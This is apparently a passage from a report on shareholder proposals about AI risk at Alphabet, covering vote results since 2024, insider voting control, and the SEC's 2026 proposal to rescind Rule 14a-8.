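Some conservative investors are also interested in AI risk. The most popular of the three proposals came from NLPC, a conservative group that has often criticised Alphabet's record on privacy. NLPC asked for a yearly report on the risks that improper use of personal, copyrighted or confidential data poses to the company and to public welfare, what Alphabet does about those risks, and how it measures whether that works. When it presented the same idea a year earlier, NLPC (2025) argued that Alphabet could use privacy to set itself apart from rivals such as Microsoft and Meta.

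The board was more specific here than on misinformation. It said that Alphabet keeps an "auditable system of record" of its models and applications, with the origin and use of the data behind each, and that it honours requests from website owners who do not want Google to train on their pages. This is reassuring if true, but it also suggests that the report would take less work to produce. A company that already has a complete, auditable record could let an outsider check a sample and publish the result.

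Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025), which advised investors before the previous year's meeting, supported NLPC's proposal because more disclosure would help shareholders understand how Alphabet manages AI risk. It also supported SHARE's request for a human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising because an independent review could benefit shareholders. It opposed a third AI proposal, on discrimination by generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reports that all three proposals failed.

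The proposal on discrimination raised the opposite concern to Vancity's. Its supporting statement, reproduced in PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*, argues that AI companies use vague policies on "misinformation" and "hate speech" to censor views on subjects such as COVID-19 and abortion. This is a serious problem for any outside assessment of false information, because the assessor would have to decide what is false. The assessor could reduce the dispute by starting with errors that almost nobody would defend, such as a wrong dose of medicine or an invented criminal record. The false statements in the Munich case were of this kind.

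### Support since 2023

The 2024 results in the table below come from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), in which the company reported its votes. The percentages include abstentions, except that the 2025 advertising figure is the one SHARE reported.

| Subject of the proposal at Alphabet | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated misinformation | 17.6% | No vote | 9.3% |
| Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 18.5% | 14.3% | No vote |
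| Oversight of AI by the board | 7.4% | No vote | 3.7% |
| Use of data in AI | No vote | 12.3% | 12.2% |

Support for a report on misinformation fell by almost half in two years. The fall among outside shareholders was just as steep. In 2024, 2.22 billion of 12.65 billion votes were in favour. If there were as many ten-vote shares then as Glass Lewis counted in 2025 (855.8 million), and all of them opposed the proposal, then:

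2.22 ÷ (12.65 − 8.56) ≈ 54%

So in 2024 a small majority of the votes from one-vote shares were probably for the report, compared with 28.6% in 2026. The same method gives about 57% for the advertising assessment in 2024.

Some investors may now be satisfied because Google has published more since then, which would support the board's case. But the requests also changed. The 2024 proposal was for a report on the risks, while Vancity wanted a third party to recommend further action, which some investors may have found too intrusive. NLPC explicitly asked about the company's operations and finances, and its proposal lost almost no support. The votes alone do not show which explanation matters most.

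Other companies' results make sense only after an adjustment for insiders. About 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a report on AI misinformation in December 2023, and about 17% did at Meta in 2024. Microsoft looks like the more worried company until one remembers that Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 61% of Meta's votes. If he opposed the proposal and every share voted, Meta's other shareholders supported it by:

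17% ÷ 39% ≈ 44%

The data proposals show the same effect. NLPC's proposal won about 36% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2024, three times its share of all votes at Alphabet. Among Alphabet's one-vote shares it won 37.6% in 2026, so outside investors in the two companies supported the proposals at similar rates.

Investors who vote for these proposals tend to give the same reason as Glass Lewis. The Italian fund manager Anima declared in advance that it would support Proposal 13. It explained that an independent assessment would let shareholders judge whether current measures work and where the gaps are, according to the *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* from PRI, a network of investors. PRI also lists Comgest and Kutxabank Gestion as in favour.

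Opponents more often explain their votes by general policy than case by case. Vanguard, Alphabet's largest holder on Glass Lewis' 2025 list, reported that its funds had supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals they considered at American companies in the 2024 season. It said that the proposals did not address financially material risks or were too prescriptive. The first reason is defensible for misinformation, because false answers have not yet cost Alphabet enough to show up in its accounts. But it is also partly circular, because investors need figures on errors and claims to judge whether the risk is material, and Alphabet has not published them.

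### What proposals achieve without a majority

Even the rejected proposals produced some information. SHARE points out that the board's opposition statement explained, for the first time since the reorganisation, where responsibility for AI lies. NLPC's proposal prompted the board to describe its system for tracking data. SHARE fairly objects that a comment made in response to a proposal is no substitute for a permanent duty, but a shareholder can still quote the comment at the next meeting and ask whether it remains true.

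*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* goes further and credits Proposal 12 with prompting Alphabet to act before the vote, because the company had created its risk and compliance committee in October 2025. The dates do not support this, since the proposal criticizes changes made that October and SHARE must therefore have written it afterwards.

According to SHARE, the committee came out of a lawsuit. Shareholders sued on Alphabet's behalf, alleging that directors had allowed anticompetitive conduct, and in a 2025 settlement the company agreed to spend $500 million over ten years and to rebuild its compliance structure. The lawsuit changed the board's committees, which none of the AI proposals did. But it followed years of antitrust investigations in the US and Europe, and investors worried about AI would rather not wait for similar investigations into AI.

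Some proposals succeed without a vote. A shareholder can withdraw a proposal in exchange for a promise, such as a new report or a meeting with the people responsible, and the company avoids a public count. Of the 627 shareholder proposals submitted to American companies in 2026, 229 did not come to a vote. Shareholders withdrew some of these after an agreement, and companies left others off the ballot. Private agreements are hard to evaluate because outsiders may not see what the company promised or whether it kept its word.

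Shareholders can also vote against directors. John Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's board, won 85% of all votes in 2026 but only an estimated 54% of the votes from shares that carry one vote each. This result shouldn't be treated as a judgment on AI, because Glass Lewis had opposed him the year before over diversity and the unequal voting rights.

### How Rule 14a-8 works

All these proposals reached the ballot through Rule 14a-8, which sets a low ownership threshold. According to Glass Lewis, an investor must have held $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one.

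A company may exclude a shareholder proposal on several grounds, including low support for earlier proposals. If shareholders have voted on much the same subject within the past five years, and most recently within the past three, the company can exclude a new proposal if the last one received less than 5% of the vote after one attempt, less than 15% after two, or less than 25% after three or more. Insider control makes these thresholds much harder to meet. At Alphabet's 2026 turnout, 15% of all votes was equivalent to about 47% of the shares that carry one vote each, and 25% was equivalent to about 78%.

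Alphabet could probably leave out NLPC's data proposal in 2027, because it has now had two votes and won about 12% in the second, even though more than a third of the outside votes supported it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* expects the proposal to return, but applies the 15% threshold only after three years. Alphabet could also leave out the proposal on board oversight, which won less than 5%. The misinformation proposal won between 5% and 15%, so Alphabet could leave it out for low support only if the 2024 version counts as the same subject.

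For decades, SEC staff informally refereed disputes over whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals. A company that wanted to exclude one asked for a no-action letter, in which staff said they would not recommend enforcement if it did. On 17 November 2025, the staff announced that they would stop answering most such requests for the 2026 season. Mondaq's *SEC streamlines the process for excluding shareholder proposals* attributes the decision to a backlog after the government shutdown, the volume of other filings, and the extensive guidance already available. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* reports that staff will not respond at all for the 2027 season.

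Companies excluded a smaller share of shareholder proposals after the SEC stepped back from reviewing decisions to exclude them. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that companies had included 66% of known proposals by mid-June 2026, up from 59% a year before. Shareholders filed six federal lawsuits over exclusions. No-action letters had given companies some protection, and without them many apparently decided that printing a proposal was safer than defending its exclusion in court.

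### The proposal to abolish the rule

The SEC's main argument for its September 2026 proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8 is that it lacks the legal authority for the rule. Congress gave it power over how companies solicit votes, and the SEC now says this does not include deciding what shareholders may vote on. To the objection that the rule is more than 80 years old, it replies that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority", as quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8*.

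The SEC also argues that the rule has not worked as intended. Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposals For The Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* lists four assumptions behind the rule that the agency considers mistaken: that proposals would be few, that they would cost companies little, that managers or shareholders would generally support them, and that state law would be clear about what shareholders can propose. The SEC also believes some investors use the rule to gain leverage in negotiations or promote political aims that other shareholders do not share.

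Alphabet's ballot gives the SEC's position some support. The company had to print and answer two proposals, out of ten, that each won less than 0.3% of the vote, and no AI proposal won a majority of outside votes. But a low vote at a company controlled by insiders is poor evidence of what shareholders at large want. A proposal for equal voting at Alphabet failed even though an estimated 96% of the one-vote shares supported it. Shareholders can also use what the SEC calls leverage to obtain a report without a vote.

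A&O Shearman calls the argument that the rule is unlawful "startling", since the rule would presumably have been unlawful for decades. It expects the answer to depend on how much latitude a court gives an agency that Congress told to protect investors. A coalition of investors petitioned the SEC in July 2026 to keep the rule. According to ESG Dive, the petition describes shareholders' voice as one of the few ways for scattered owners to hold managers to account. *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out the compromises the petition offers, such as limiting no-action letters to disputed exclusions or important policy questions. That would address the complaint that proposals take up too much of the staff's time, but not the claim that the rule is unlawful.

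Without the rule, state law and each company's documents would determine whether the company has to print a proposal. Investors could still send their own voting materials to other shareholders, but doing so costs far more than $2,000. The SEC says online communication has made it cheaper. The lower cost helps a large pension fund more than an individual.

A linked change to Rule 14a-4 would weaken such campaigns. A company could briefly describe an outside proposal in its proxy statement, state how it intends to vote, and then cast the votes of everyone who returned its card without ticking an opt-out box. If a pension fund campaigned for an AI risk report and 30% of shareholders returned the company's card without noticing the box, the board could cast all their votes against the report. The contents page of the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*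 (2026) lists two alternatives that the agency considered, which were reversing the default and providing a separate box for each proposal. Either would make shareholders less likely to give the board their votes by accident.

### Notices of exempt solicitation

The SEC has separately proposed ending notices of exempt solicitation, the filings that SHARE and Zevin used to answer Alphabet's board. The agency describes this as part of modernising its rules for current technology. Investors could still publish the same text on a website.

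The notices matter because they let shareholders answer the board's response to their proposal. Rule 14a-8 limits a proposal and its supporting statement to 500 words, and the board's reply appears after them in the proxy statement. SHARE wrote its proposal before seeing the board's claim that model cards and progress reports showed good oversight. It responded in a notice dated 29 April 2026, five days after Alphabet released the proxy statement.

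Some evidence suggests that the notices reach the people who advise on votes. Glass Lewis republished its 2025 advice on Alphabet only to add links to notices about two AI proposals. If the SEC ends the filings, readers will have to find the investors' replies themselves, while the board's statement will still come with the ballot.

The public had until 20 November 2026 to comment on the proposed rescission. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026), in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, considers adoption likely, perhaps with small adjustments, because Republicans appointed all the current commissioners. Corso (2026), in *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits*, reports that some commenters warned that companies could face more shareholder lawsuits. This is plausible, given what a lawsuit achieved at Alphabet and how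 many lawsuits followed the staff's withdrawal. On 1 December, McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, was still giving investors arguments to use in Congress. The SEC had not yet made a final decision, so shareholders will probably be able to propose AI reports under the old rule in 2027.
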